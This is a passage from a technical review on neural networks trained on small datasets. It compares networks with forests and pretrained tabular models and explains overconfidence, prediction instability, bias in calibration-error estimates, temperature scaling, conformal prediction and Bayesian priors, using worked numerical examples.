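logit(x) = W₁h₁(x) + W₂h₂(x) + … + W₁₀₀h₁₀₀(x).

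Each weight can be split into K parts, W_m = α_{m,1} + … + α_{m,K}. Sub-network k uses only the k-th parts,

f_k(x) = α_{1,k}h₁(x) + … + α_{100,k}h₁₀₀(x),

and the K sub-networks add up to the original logit for every input. There are endless ways to do this, and most are uninteresting. Giving each of ten sub-networks a tenth of every weight, for example, produces ten copies of the same classifier. Olson and colleagues therefore forced a random half of the parts in each sub-network to be zero, so that different sub-networks rely on different units. They also required every sub-network to classify every training case correctly.

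After training, the values h_m(x) for the training cases are fixed numbers, so all these conditions are linear in the α's. Linear programming, a standard method for such problems, can then find a solution or show that none exists. The conditions are demanding because, with ten sub-networks and 400 training cases, 500 free parts must satisfy 100 equations and 4,000 inequalities. In several experiments, the search failed for networks with few hidden layers.

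Deep networks often performed well on small datasets. In a simulation, Olson and colleagues placed 400 training points on a square grid. Points inside a small central circle were always positive, and points outside it were positive with probability 0.15. A neural network and a random forest both fitted every training label, even the noisy ones, and reached test accuracies of 85% and 84%. Wrong predictions around the noisy points were confined to small areas. The paper puts the lowest possible error at about 10%, but the circle's stated radius of 0.3 implies about 14%. If the higher figure is right, both methods came close to the best achievable result. The researchers also split the network into eight sub-networks, each of which fitted the training data perfectly. The sub-networks had test accuracies of 79% to 82%, lower than the full network's, and their errors had an average correlation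 of 60%.

Results on real data were less uniform. On a tic-tac-toe dataset, the error correlation was only about 0.25, and the full network beat its best sub-network. On an Australian credit dataset, however, the best sub-network beat the full network by 6% on average.

The same reviewer considered the requirement of perfect training accuracy a fundamental weakness. It may be reasonable for data with many features, but on other datasets a good network should not fit every label, and the method cannot explain why such a network predicts well. Olson and colleagues applied it only to networks that had reached 100% training accuracy, on datasets with at least 500 cases. The reviewer also noted that a forest gives its trees equal weight, whereas the linear program uses the training labels to choose the α's. The reviewer added that the paper never relates the error correlations to how well each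 network predicts. A split found after training shows that the last hidden layer is highly redundant, but such a split could exist even if training did not work by averaging.

### Forests and networks as the sample grows

Olson and colleagues used each dataset at its full size, but Xu, Kinfu and colleagues (2021) varied the size in *When are Deep Networks really better than Decision Forests*. They took 72 tabular datasets, capped each at 10,000 cases, and trained on eight subsets of increasing size. The smallest subset had five times as many cases as classes, or ten cases for a yes-or-no outcome. Their forests had 500 trees, and their networks had one to three hidden layers of 20 to 400 units.

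They measured accuracy by Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (accuracy − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

On a balanced yes-or-no task, 80% accuracy gives a kappa of 0.6. At the larger sample sizes, forests tended to have higher kappa, but networks tended to have lower expected calibration error (ECE). At the smallest sizes, forests had the lower ECE. Results varied widely between datasets. The paper's summary is that forests excel on tabular data with small samples, but "small" here means anything up to 10,000 cases, and the forests' lead in accuracy was clearest towards the upper end of that range.

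Two design choices limit what we can infer about very small samples. Xu and colleagues tuned both methods on the whole dataset and reused the settings for every subset, so a network trained on ten cases might have a weight penalty chosen for thousands of cases. They list separate tuning for each sample size as future work. They also computed the ECE with 40 bins. A dataset of 500 cases leaves 100 for each test, an average of 2.5 per bin, and with so few cases chance alone produces large gaps between confidence and accuracy.

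The crossover was clearer on photographs. Although the forest had no information about which pixels were neighbours, it beat convolutional networks on tasks with three or eight classes when there were fewer than about 100 training images. When the networks had to train as quickly as the forest, the crossover moved to about 1,000 images. With 10,000 images, the most accurate model was always ResNet-18, an 18-layer network pretrained on other photographs, with only its last layer retrained. On a task with 90 classes, ResNet-18 beat the forest at every training set size.

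The same kind of network, ResNet-18, did worst on recordings of spoken digits, with at most 480 training examples. The forest did best with eight classes and about as well as the simpler networks with three. Xu and colleagues attribute ResNet-18's failure to the small samples. Another possible cause is that features learned from photographs suit sound spectrograms poorly.

### Where networks stand in 2026

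Networks do better in newer benchmarks, largely because of better training recipes, tuning and averaging. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51, each with at least 500 training cases. For most methods, they tried the default settings and 200 random ones, then took a weighted average of the resulting models. Evaluated this way, the best networks equalled or beat boosted trees, which are decision trees added one after another to correct the remaining errors. With tuning but no averaging across settings, CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, came first.

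The benchmark rates methods with Elo points, as in chess. The default random forest has 1,000 points, and a 400-point lead corresponds to winning ten out of eleven comparisons. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, a third-party copy of the leaderboard from June 2026, gives 1,513 points to RealMLP, the best conventionally trained network, and 1,171 to the random forest, both after tuning and averaging. This 342-point gap implies that RealMLP wins about 88% of the time. On the 36 smallest datasets, RealMLP leads the best boosted trees by 94 points, which implies a 63% win rate. These results reverse the ranking that Olson and colleagues found, but they required training hundreds of models for each dataset.

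Pretrained tabular models such as TabPFN, a different kind of large network, now do best on small tables. They learn from many other datasets, then take the new training cases as input and predict without adjusting any weights. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared 11 methods on 142 datasets, including a group with only 100 to 1,000 training cases. The pretrained models dominated on datasets of up to 10,000 cases. Trees and conventionally trained networks still did best on datasets with more than 100,000 cases and on grouped data, where the test cases come from a group absent from the training set, such as a new hospital. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026) reported that the strongest version of the company's new model beat RealMLP in 96% of comparisons on the 51 datasets and in 79% on the newer collection. TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million parameters, far more than the networks that memorise small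 tables, but none of its parameters are fitted to the small table.

These comparisons are not entirely independent. Prior Labs sells TabPFN, and its staff helped write *Beyond IID*. Erickson's co-authors include developers of TabPFN and RealMLP, as their paper discloses. The code for both benchmarks is public, so others can rerun the tests. Neither benchmark covers datasets with fewer than 100 training cases. For yes-or-no outcomes, Erickson and colleagues score methods by AUROC, which does not measure calibration.

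### Two points and one weight

A model with a single weight is enough to show how probabilities can deteriorate while accuracy stays the same. Let the input x be either 1 or −1, each equally often, and let the label y also be 1 or −1. The label matches the sign of x with probability 0.8. The model is a logistic regression,

P(y = 1 | x) = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)),

and the training data are two cases, x = 1 with label 1 and x = −1 with label −1. Both labels happen to match, as they do in 0.8², or 64%, of such samples.

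The average training NLL is ln(1 + e^(−w)), which falls as w rises and never reaches a minimum. Gradient descent with a step size of 1 adds 1/(1 + e^w) to the weight at each step. This amount is always positive, so w grows without limit, though more and more slowly. On new cases, a fifth of the labels do not match, and the expected NLL is

0.8 × ln(1 + e^(−w)) + 0.2 × ln(1 + e^w) = ln(1 + e^(−w)) + 0.2w.

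It is lowest at w = ln 4 = 1.39, where the model gives the matching label its true probability of 0.8. The table follows the weight from w = 0.

| Steps (about) | w | Probability of matching label | Training NLL | Test error | Test NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 20% | 0.50 |
| 150 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 20% | 1.01 |
| 22,000 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 20% | 2.00 |

The test error is 20% for any positive w, because the predicted label depends only on the sign of x. In under 30 steps, the test NLL rises above 0.69, the score of a constant 0.5 forecast, and stays above it, even though the model still predicts 80% of the labels correctly. The training NLL keeps improving, so the problem can't be detected from the training data.

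More data would fix this model. If eight of ten labels matched, the two mismatches would keep the weight at 1.39. A large network lacks this limit because it can fit the mismatches too, so it can behave like the two-point model even with thousands of cases.

Stopping after four steps or adding a penalty of 0.072w² to the training NLL would give the right probability here. But both numbers depend on the 20% noise rate, which can't be estimated from two matching labels. Temperature scaling would also work, with a divisor of 3.6 for w = 5, but finding that divisor requires held-out cases that contain some of the noise.

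### Overconfidence in image networks

In *Small Data, Big Decisions*, Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020) trained a wide range of architectures on image benchmarks, using anything from the full dataset down to a few images per class. On the smaller subsets of ImageNet, ResNet-101, a 101-layer network, memorised its training images within a few thousand steps. With further training, its negative log-likelihood (NLL) on held-out images rose steeply, while its error rate levelled off. They concluded that the networks were mainly becoming "unduly confident" and that the boundaries between classes were not deteriorating.

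Their training schedule made this likely, because they used the same number of steps for every subset size. For ImageNet, this was about 250,000 steps of 256 images each. With only 2,300 training images, the network would train on each one about 28,000 times.

To correct the confidence, Bornschein and colleagues set aside a tenth of the available images and used them to fit a single temperature during training, without changing the network. The corrected NLL no longer showed the overfitting, and it closely followed the error rate across architectures and sample sizes. We would expect this if most of the damage lies in the scale of the logits, as in the two-point model. Some damage did not come from the scale, because they still regularly saw a small loss of performance around the point where the training error had nearly reached zero. Stopping earlier could avoid this loss.

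Larger networks did not perform worse on small datasets. With only about 2.3 training images per class, a ResNet-101 with four times the usual number of channels, and so 16 times the parameters, did no worse than the standard one. Near-best results required about the same width with 10,000 training images as with 1.2 million. The ranking of architectures also did not change with sample size by more than chance could explain, as long as all of them were large enough. Bornschein and colleagues offer this last finding as a hypothesis, without a theory to support it. ResNet-18 did poorly on spoken digits, but this is not a clear counterexample because that network started from features learned on photographs.

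These benchmarks have few wrong labels and roughly balanced classes. Medical outcomes are often much noisier, so a network that memorises them becomes confident in more wrong labels. A single temperature also scales all the logits by the same factor, so it can't lower confidence in an unreliable prediction without lowering it in the reliable ones.

### One patient and a hundred trained networks

Training usually starts from random weights and takes the cases in random order, so two runs on the same data can end with different predictions for the same person. Miller and Blume (2026) measured the size of these differences in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*. They simulated patients with five predictors, three of which affected the outcome, and trained each model 100 times on either 500 or 5,000 cases. The largest network had two hidden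 layers and 33,841 parameters, or about 68 per case in the smaller samples. All the models had a penalty on large weights.

For each of 10,000 test patients, Miller and Blume computed the width of the interval containing the middle 95% of the 100 predicted risks. They also computed a flip rate, the share of pairs of trained models that put the patient on opposite sides of a decision threshold, here a risk of about 53%. The flip rate is highest, at about 50%, when half the models fall on each side.

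The table gives the results for patients whose true risk was between 40% and 50%. Each cell shows the interval width in percentage points, followed by the flip rate. In the first two rows, each run used a new training sample. In the last two, the runs differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the cases.

| What changed between runs | Logistic regression, deterministic solver (6 parameters) | Logistic regression, stochastic gradient descent (6) | Small network (281) | Large network (33,841) |
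|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of 500 | 26.0; 30% | 24.0; 28% | 38.9; 37% | 49.1; 40% |
| Sample of 5,000 | 8.1; 10% | 11.4; 13% | 12.8; 14% | 15.4; 16% |
| Seed only, 500 cases | 0; 0% | 8.3; 6% | 10.7; 8% | 13.7; 6% |
| Seed only, 5,000 cases | 0; 0% | 10.5; 10% | 6.9; 5% | 9.3; 7% |

With 500 cases, the large network might have predicted a risk of 20% or 70% for a patient whose true risk was 45%, depending on which patients were in the training sample. The range was about half as wide for logistic regression. Patients at very low or very high risk had narrower ranges, and their classification almost never changed.

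These differences barely affect the usual scores. Averaged over runs with new samples of 500 cases, the large network had an accuracy of 73.0% and an NLL of 0.536, compared with 73.4% and 0.523 for logistic regression with the deterministic solver. Predicting 57% for a patient whose true risk is 45% raises the expected NLL by only 0.03, so errors of that size can be common without changing an average over 10,000 patients much.

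Miller and Blume describe the variation due to the seed alone as comparable to that from a new training sample. With 500 cases, this overstates the seed's effect, since the interval was 13.7 points wide across seeds and 49.1 across new samples. The description is more accurate with 5,000 cases, where the widths were 9.3 and 15.4. Ten times as much data cut the effect of the sample by a factor of about three, as the usual square-root rule predicts, but cut the effect of the seed by only a third.

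Seed effects can also come from the optimiser, not only from having more parameters than cases. A logistic regression with six parameters and a weight penalty has one best fit, and a deterministic solver finds it every time. The same model gave intervals 8.3 and 10.5 points wide when trained by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a few cases at a time. With 5,000 cases it was less stable than the large network. Some of the networks' instability probably also comes from the optimiser stopping near a good fit instead of reaching it, and smaller steps towards the end of training might reduce that part.

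Miller and Blume repeated the exercise with GUSTO-I, a trial of treatments for heart attacks in which 7% of patients died within 30 days. A sample of 500 therefore contains only about 35 deaths. The networks' predictions again varied more than those of logistic regression, especially for patients at high risk. The decision threshold was a risk of about 7%, so most of that variation did not move patients across it.

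Training runs can all agree on a wrong risk. In the two-point example, the weight keeps growing for every seed, so all runs predict a probability near 1 when the true one is 0.8. Training on new samples would reveal the error. In 32% of them, exactly one label matches, so the weight settles at zero and the prediction is 0.5. In 4%, neither label matches, so the weight heads towards minus infinity and the prediction towards 0. Averaged over all these samples, the prediction for a matching label is 0.64 × 1 + 0.32 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 0 = 0.8, which is correct. Someone with only two cases can't compute this average because they have no new samples.

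Two models can both be perfectly calibrated and still disagree. For example, if the risk of a disease depends on age and sex, a calibrated model that uses only age may give a patient a 20% risk, while one that uses only sex gives the same patient 40%.

Choices that analysts make before training can matter more than the random seed or the training sample. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) trained 59,400 models of ovarian cancer risk at each of three sample sizes and applied them to the same 100 patients. The models were logistic regressions, random forests and boosted trees, not neural networks, and were trained mostly on synthetic patients modelled on real ones. When only the training sample changed, the middle 95% of a patient's predicted risks spanned 22 percentage points on average with 400 training cases and 4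 points with 10,000. When the model type, measurement definitions and source hospital also varied, the span with 10,000 cases was 39 points, although the average AUROC stayed between 0.92 and 0.93.

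## How well can calibration be measured or corrected with few held-out cases?

A few dozen held-out cases are enough to reveal severe overconfidence but too few to distinguish a well-calibrated model from a slightly miscalibrated one. The expected calibration error (ECE) is especially misleading with so few cases, because chance alone pushes it above zero. A correction with only one parameter, fitted to about 20 cases, can still improve a badly overconfident model. Conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set prediction intervals, can guarantee 90% coverage with as few as nine cases, but only on average.

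### The calibration error of a perfect model

Take a perfectly calibrated model that gives each of ten test cases a probability of 80%. The number of events among them follows a binomial distribution, and it equals 8 only 30% of the time. The expected gap between the observed frequency and the stated 80% is

Σ |k/10 − 0.8| × C(10, k) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2¹⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.097, summed over k = 0, …, 10.

The ECE is a weighted average of these gaps, which are all positive and cannot cancel, so adding more bins of ten cases doesn't lower its expected value. Bins of ten cases with other stated probabilities also have an expected gap, which is 0.12 at 50% and 0.06 at 95%.

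In larger bins, the observed frequency is roughly normal with standard error σ = √(p(1 − p)/n), so its average absolute error is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. For p = 0.8, the average error is 0.10 with ten cases per bin, 0.03 with 100, and 0.01 with about 1,000. At this confidence, the 2.5 cases per bin in some of the tests by Xu and colleagues would produce an ECE of about 0.2.

Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call this effect folding, because taking absolute values folds the negative errors onto the positive side. If the true gap is e, the expected estimate is

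σ√(2/π) × exp(−e²/(2σ²)) + e × [2Φ(e/σ) − 1],

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The bias is largest for a perfect model and disappears when the true gap is several standard errors wide. The table shows the result for a model that always states 80%.

| True frequency | True error | Expected estimate, 10 cases per bin | Expected estimate, 100 cases per bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 0.097 | 0.032 |
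| 75% | 0.05 | 0.110 | 0.055 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.211 | 0.200 |

With ten cases per bin, a model that is five points too confident looks barely worse than a perfect one.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues found the same effect in the GUSTO-I heart-attack data. They fitted a logistic regression to 8,830 patients and measured the average distance between its smoothed calibration curve and perfect calibration. For this same model, the estimate averaged 1.30 percentage points with 500 test patients and 0.44 points with 32,000. For a second regression, fitted to only 500 patients, the averages were 1.94 points with 500 test patients and 1.59 with 32,000. The second model's calibration error was therefore about 3.6 times the first's when measured on 32,000 patients, but appeared to be only 1.5 times as large when measured on 500. The bias also makes a small subgroup of patients look worse calibrated than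 a large one even when the two are equally well calibrated.

*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) used simulations to estimate the smallest miscalibration a test can reliably detect, measured as root-mean-square calibration error. With fewer than 500 cases, the miscalibration had to exceed 10%, and detecting 2% took more than 10,000 cases. The paper recommends bins with equal numbers of cases instead of equal widths, because image networks are usually so confident that most cases fall into the top equal-width bin, leaving the others nearly empty.

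### Subtracting the bias

Suppose a model gives each of 10 cases an 80% probability of an event, and the event occurs in 7 of them. The observed gap is 0.10, with an estimated standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/10) = 0.145. The method in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) treats 0.10 as the true gap and calculates the average absolute gap that repeated tests would give, which is 0.142. It then subtracts the excess of 0.042 from the observed gap, leaving 0.058. This correction is usually too small when the model is nearly calibrated, because the observed gap it starts from is already biased upward.

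Sadatsafavi and colleagues instead look for the true gap that would produce an average estimate of 0.10. Even a perfectly calibrated model would average 0.116 with this standard error, so no true gap fits this example and they set it to zero. Their preferred version shrinks the whole calibration curve towards the diagonal by a single factor. In simulations of perfectly calibrated models with 250 to 4,000 test cases, it cut the average estimated gap from 2.5 to 0.8 percentage points.

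For miscalibrated models, this version removed 72% of the bias, but the average distance between the estimate and the truth only fell from 1.27 to 1.24 points, because subtraction can't remove the random scatter of a small sample. *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing* (2025) notes that no formula can give unbiased estimates of this error in general.

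A confidence interval at least shows how imprecise an observed frequency is. If 8 of 10 cases have the event, the 95% interval for the true frequency (by Wilson's formula) is 49% to 94%, and if 80 of 100 do, it is 71% to 87%. Intervals for the calibration error itself are harder to construct. The usual bootstrap recalculates the error on many resampled test sets, but every result is positive, so the interval excludes zero even for a perfect model. Correcting the bias within each resample can produce zeros, but Sadatsafavi and colleagues leave the coverage of such intervals to future work.

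### Slopes, scores and the number of events

The calibration slope uses all test cases at once and takes no absolute values, so chance can move it in either direction. Van Calster and colleagues consider it defensible to report only the slope and the calibration intercept for small datasets. The intercept measures whether predicted risks are too high or too low overall. Even when both values are good, the calibration curve can still bend away from the diagonal in places.

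Clinical statisticians commonly ask for at least 200 patients with the event and 200 without it to estimate a calibration curve, and at least 100 of each to estimate only the calibration slope. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, resampled a large dataset to test six published models and recommended at least 100 events, ideally 200 or more. If 7% of patients die, as in GUSTO-I, observing 200 deaths takes about 2,900 patients.

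Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, prefer a calculation tailored to each model. Their example model predicts deterioration in hospital patients with COVID-19, 43% of whom deteriorate. Assuming the model was perfectly calibrated, they simulated 100 validation studies of 100 patients each. At a predicted risk of 90%, the estimated calibration curves ranged from about 60% to 100%. The table gives their results for larger studies, except that the first two interval widths are scaled from their figure for 949 patients by the square-root rule.

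| Patients | Events | Spread of calibration curves in most regions | Width of 95% interval for the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 233 | 100 | 20 to 25 points | 0.61 |
| 466 | 200 | 15 to 20 points | 0.43 |
| 949 | 408 | 5 to 15 points | 0.30 |
| 2,137 | 918 | 5 to 10 points | 0.20 |

Riley and colleagues settled on a sample size of 949 patients. By the same scaling, an estimated calibration slope of 1 from a study of 100 patients would have an interval from about 0.54 to 1.46, which is consistent with either serious overconfidence or serious underconfidence.

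Averages of proper scores, such as the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood (NLL), have no upward bias on a small test set, but they are still noisy. Suppose the true probability of an event is 80%, and one model predicts 80% while another predicts 90%. The overconfident model's expected Brier score is worse by 0.01. With ten test cases, it still gets the better score 38% of the time, when the event occurs in nine or ten of them. With 100 cases, this happens 8% of the time. Comparing models on the same test cases helps, because much of the noise in the outcomes affects both scores similarly.

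### Are there enough data to rank the methods?

The ranking of uncertainty methods also depends on which training sample they receive. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, propose a framework for deciding whether there is enough evidence to rank methods. They compared six methods on one synthetic and four real regression datasets, using small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. For each training size, they drew 50 training sets from a pool and scored every trained model on a fixed test set.

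Their main score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score to quantities. It integrates the squared difference between the predicted cumulative distribution and a step at the true value, so lower is better. They model the score of method m on training set i as

score = μₘ + γᵢ + noise with standard deviation σₘ,

where μₘ is the method's long-run average and γᵢ is the shared effect of an easy or difficult training set. A Bayesian analysis then gives the probability that one method's average is better than another's. The table compares Monte Carlo dropout, which averages predictions from one network with random units switched off, with a deep ensemble. Values near 1 favour dropout and values near 0 favour the ensemble.

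| Training cases | Kin8nm | Concrete | Energy | Yacht | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.02 | – | 1.00 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.95 | – | – | 1.00 |

No single sample size makes the ranking reliable across datasets, and on two of them the winner changes as the training set grows.

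Even a near-certain difference in averages may not show up in a new experiment. On the synthetic data with 50 training cases, the average CRPS was 0.192 for dropout and 0.206 for the ensemble, with standard deviations of 0.015 and 0.017 between training sets. Zhan and colleagues define the minimum detectable difference as

0.84 × √(variance of the estimated difference in averages + σ²_A + σ²_B).

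The minimum difference here was 0.021, meaning that a true difference of this size would have the right sign in 80% of new experiments. (The paper's appendix gives a factor of 1.28, which corresponds to 90%, but its results fit 0.84, which corresponds to 80%.) The observed difference was smaller than this minimum, and a new experiment would favour dropout only 72% of the time. Reaching 80% took at least 200 training cases.

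The framework suits benchmark designers better than someone with a single small dataset. It requires a pool to draw 50 training sets from, and it can't show how many test cases are enough because the test set never changes. The training sets also overlap: on Yacht, two samples of 100 from a pool of 215 share about 47 cases on average. Probabilities near 0 or 1 therefore probably overstate the certainty.

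### Testing on every case without training on it

Setting aside 100 of 200 cases for testing halves the training data. Cross-validation avoids this by dividing the cases into, say, ten folds of 20. Ten models each train on a different nine folds and predict the remaining one. This gives 200 predictions, each from a model that was not trained on that case, and the analyst can calculate the calibration slope or Brier score from all of them.

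These scores describe models trained on 180 cases, not the final model trained on 200. The models also share most of their training data, so the scores from the ten folds are not independent and the usual standard error is often too small. Folds also need similar event rates. Suppose 10 of 20 patients have the disease, and leave-one-out cross-validation is used to test a model that always predicts the base rate in its training data. The model gives every ill patient 9/19 and every healthy patient 10/19, so its AUROC is 0, even though it uses no information about individual patients.

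A good cross-validated calibration slope does not guarantee that the refitted model's slope will be good. Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2025), in *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models*, point out that common formulas calculate the training size that gives an average slope of 0.9. Individual models trained on samples of that size can have slopes far from 0.9.

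Choosing settings on the same cases used to test them inflates the measured accuracy of the chosen setting. If 50 settings all had a true accuracy of 70% and were tested on 100 cases, each measured accuracy would have a standard error of 4.6 points. If the errors in these measurements were independent, the best of the 50 would score about 80% on average by luck. With 10,000 test cases, it would score about 71%. Real settings make similar errors, so the inflation is usually smaller.

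The same leak occurs when an analyst selects features using all the cases before dividing them, or puts two records from one patient into different folds. Nested cross-validation prevents the tuning leak by choosing the settings in a second round of cross-validation within each outer training set and using the held-out outer fold only for the final score. With ten outer folds, five inner folds and 50 settings, this takes 2,500 training runs plus ten final fits.

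### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects a trained classifier without changing its weights:

1. Set aside labelled cases that the network did not train on.
2. Run the network on them and record the logits z₁, …, z_C, one for each class.
3. For a trial temperature T, calculate the probabilities pⱼ = exp(zⱼ/T)/Σ exp(zₖ/T) and the average NLL.
4. Find the T with the lowest NLL by a one-dimensional search.
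5. Divide the logits of every new case by this T.

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and one below 1 does the opposite. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

The invented model with risks of 0.9 and 0.1 needed a temperature of 2.6 because it was always 90% confident but right only 70% of the time. With 20 validation cases, the search finds this value if the model is right on 14. By chance it might be right on 16 or 12, each about one standard deviation away, which would give a temperature of 1.6 or 5.4 and a confidence of 80% or 60%. Even then, the expected NLL on new cases would be about 0.64 or 0.63, much better than 0.76 without correction and close to the best possible 0.61.

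Five validation cases are too few to fit a temperature reliably. In 17% of samples, the model gets all five right and the fitted temperature goes to zero, which makes every new prediction completely certain. In another 16%, it gets at most two right and the temperature goes to infinity, which makes every new prediction 50%.

More flexible corrections need more data because they can fit the noise in the validation labels. In large samples, each fitted parameter adds about 1/(2n) to the expected NLL on new cases, where n is the number of validation cases. With 50 cases, this increase is about 0.01 for temperature scaling, which fits one parameter. For ten classes, vector scaling fits a multiplier and an offset for each class, or 20 parameters, so the increase is roughly 0.2. Matrix scaling replaces each logit with a weighted sum of all ten plus an offset, which takes 110 parameters and makes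 it overparameterised with 50 cases.

Histogram binning, which replaces each stated probability by the observed frequency in its bin, has the same problem. With three cases per bin and a true frequency of 80%, 52% of bins contain only events or only non-events. The corrected probability in those bins is 0 or 1, so a single new case with the opposite outcome makes the NLL infinite.

Using expected calibration error (ECE) to choose among corrections adds another source of error. Roelofs and colleagues compared temperature scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function, on ten image classifiers. Choosing by standard ECE led to the same method as choosing by their best estimate of the true error for only three of the ten. Choosing by their less biased estimator, which adds bins only while observed frequencies keep rising with confidence, did so for seven.

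Out-of-fold predictions can be used to fit the temperature, so the final network can still train on all the data. However, these predictions come from networks that differ slightly from the final one, and a fair test of the correction still requires cases not used to fit it. Averaging the predictions of an ensemble changes the probabilities, so a temperature fitted to the separate networks may not suit the averaged prediction.

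### Intervals from past errors

Split conformal prediction works with any trained model. For a quantity such as blood pressure, the analyst applies the model to n calibration cases that it did not train on and sorts the absolute errors. A 90% interval adds the same margin on either side of every new prediction. This margin is the k-th smallest error, where k is 0.9 × (n + 1) rounded up. With 20 calibration cases, k = 19, so the margin is the second-largest error.

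If the new case comes from the same population as the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 21 errors. It falls within the margin at 19 of those ranks, so the probability of coverage is 19/21, or 90.5%. This holds for any distribution of errors without ties and for any model, even a badly overfitted one, although a bad model gets wide intervals. With nine calibration cases, the margin is the largest error. With eight, k would be 9, which is more than the number of calibration errors, so no finite margin guarantees 90% coverage.

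The 90.5% coverage is an average over all possible calibration samples. Each particular sample fixes the margin, which determines the coverage for all future cases. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, derives the exact distribution of this coverage, Beta(k, n + 1 − k).

| Calibration cases | Distribution of coverage | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance that coverage is below 80% |
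|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Beta(9, 1) | 0.900 | 0.090 | 13% |
| 20 | Beta(19, 2) | 0.905 | 0.063 | 7% |
| 100 | Beta(91, 10) | 0.901 | 0.030 | 0.2% |

With 20 calibration cases, coverage falls below the 90% target in 39% of samples. Marques finds that 128 calibration cases are needed for coverage to be within five points of 90% with 95% probability. Checking coverage on only 20 test cases adds more noise, raising the standard deviation of the observed coverage to about 0.09.

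*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guarantee for the single predictor a user deploys. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) similarly uses the Beta distribution of coverage to choose a margin that achieves the desired coverage with a stated confidence. By this calculation, 90% coverage with 95% confidence requires at least 29 calibration cases, because a margin equal to the largest of n calibration errors gives at least 90% coverage with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

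Neither guarantee applies to a particular patient. If the intervals always cover the 80% of patients who are easy to predict, overall coverage can be 90% even though the remaining patients are covered only half the time. *Stable Localized Conformal Prediction via Transduction* (2026) notes that coverage for each individual case is often unattainable without strong assumptions. Calibrating each known group separately gives each group an average guarantee, but every group then needs at least nine calibration cases.

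The ranking argument also fails if the population changes. Zhan and colleagues tested conformal prediction as one of six methods, using a fifth of each training set for calibration. With 500 training cases, 100 of them for calibration, the 90% intervals covered 90% of test cases on Kin8nm but only 59% on Concrete. An unlucky calibration sample can't explain this, since coverage would vary between samples with a standard deviation of about 3 points, and 59% is an average over 50 samples. The Concrete test cases probably differed systematically from the training pool, as they would if the split followed the order of a sorted file. If so, the Concrete rankings above also reflect performance on a changed population.

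## What does a prior do when the data leave most parameters undetermined?

Under a simple Gaussian prior, the posterior keeps the prior's full spread in every direction that the data do not constrain. An overparameterised model therefore has some uncertainty where a single exact fit has none, but the amount is an assumption. Analysts often estimate the prior's scale from the same few data points. In some simulated clinical datasets of 30 or 50 patients, this made the predicted risks worse calibrated than using no prior.

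### The posterior for a linear model

Let y hold the n training targets and X the inputs, one row per case, with y = Xw + noise. The noise is normal with variance σ². The prior makes the weights independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance τ². Multiplying the prior by the probability of the targets and taking logarithms gives

ln p(w | y) = −|y − Xw|²/(2σ²) − |w|²/(2τ²) + constant,

where |·|² is a sum of squares. This is quadratic in w, so the posterior is also normal. Its curvature gives the covariance S, and setting its gradient to zero gives the mean m:

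S = (XᵀX/σ² + I/τ²)⁻¹, m = SXᵀy/σ².

For a new input x, the posterior predictive distribution has mean xᵀm and variance xᵀSx + σ², where xᵀSx is the epistemic variance and σ² is the noise variance.

With more weights than cases, XᵀX has no inverse, but XᵀX + I/τ² does. The posterior variance stays at its prior value, τ², along any direction in weight space that leaves all training predictions unchanged. A linear model with 1,000 weights and 100 cases has at least 900 independent directions of this kind.

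The earlier system of three weights and two observations has only one. Its exact fits are w = (0, 1, 1) + t(1, 1, −1), with squared weights adding up to 2 + 3t². As the noise shrinks to zero, the posterior keeps only these exact fits and weights them by their prior density. With τ = 1, this density is proportional to

exp(−(2 + 3t²)/2),

so t is normal with mean 0 and variance 1/3. The posterior mean is (0, 1, 1), the same as the minimum-norm fit. At the two training inputs the predictions do not depend on t, so their variance is zero. It is also zero at (1, 1, 2), the sum of the training inputs. At (1, 1, 0), the prediction is 1 + 2t, which has mean 1 and standard deviation 2/√3 = 1.15. The posterior thus separates the predictions that the data settle from those they leave open, which the minimum-norm fit alone cannot do.

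The figure of 1.15 comes entirely from the prior. It becomes 11.5 with τ = 10 and 0.115 with τ = 0.1. The posterior mean stays at (0, 1, 1) and fits both targets perfectly in all three cases, so training error cannot be used to choose τ. If the prior's scale changes only along (1, 1, −1), the probability of the two targets also stays the same, because they do not depend on t. Repeating the measurements at the same two inputs would not help either. Only a measurement at an input whose target depends on t, such as (1, 1, 0), could reveal a bad choice of scale.

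### Weight decay keeps one point of the posterior

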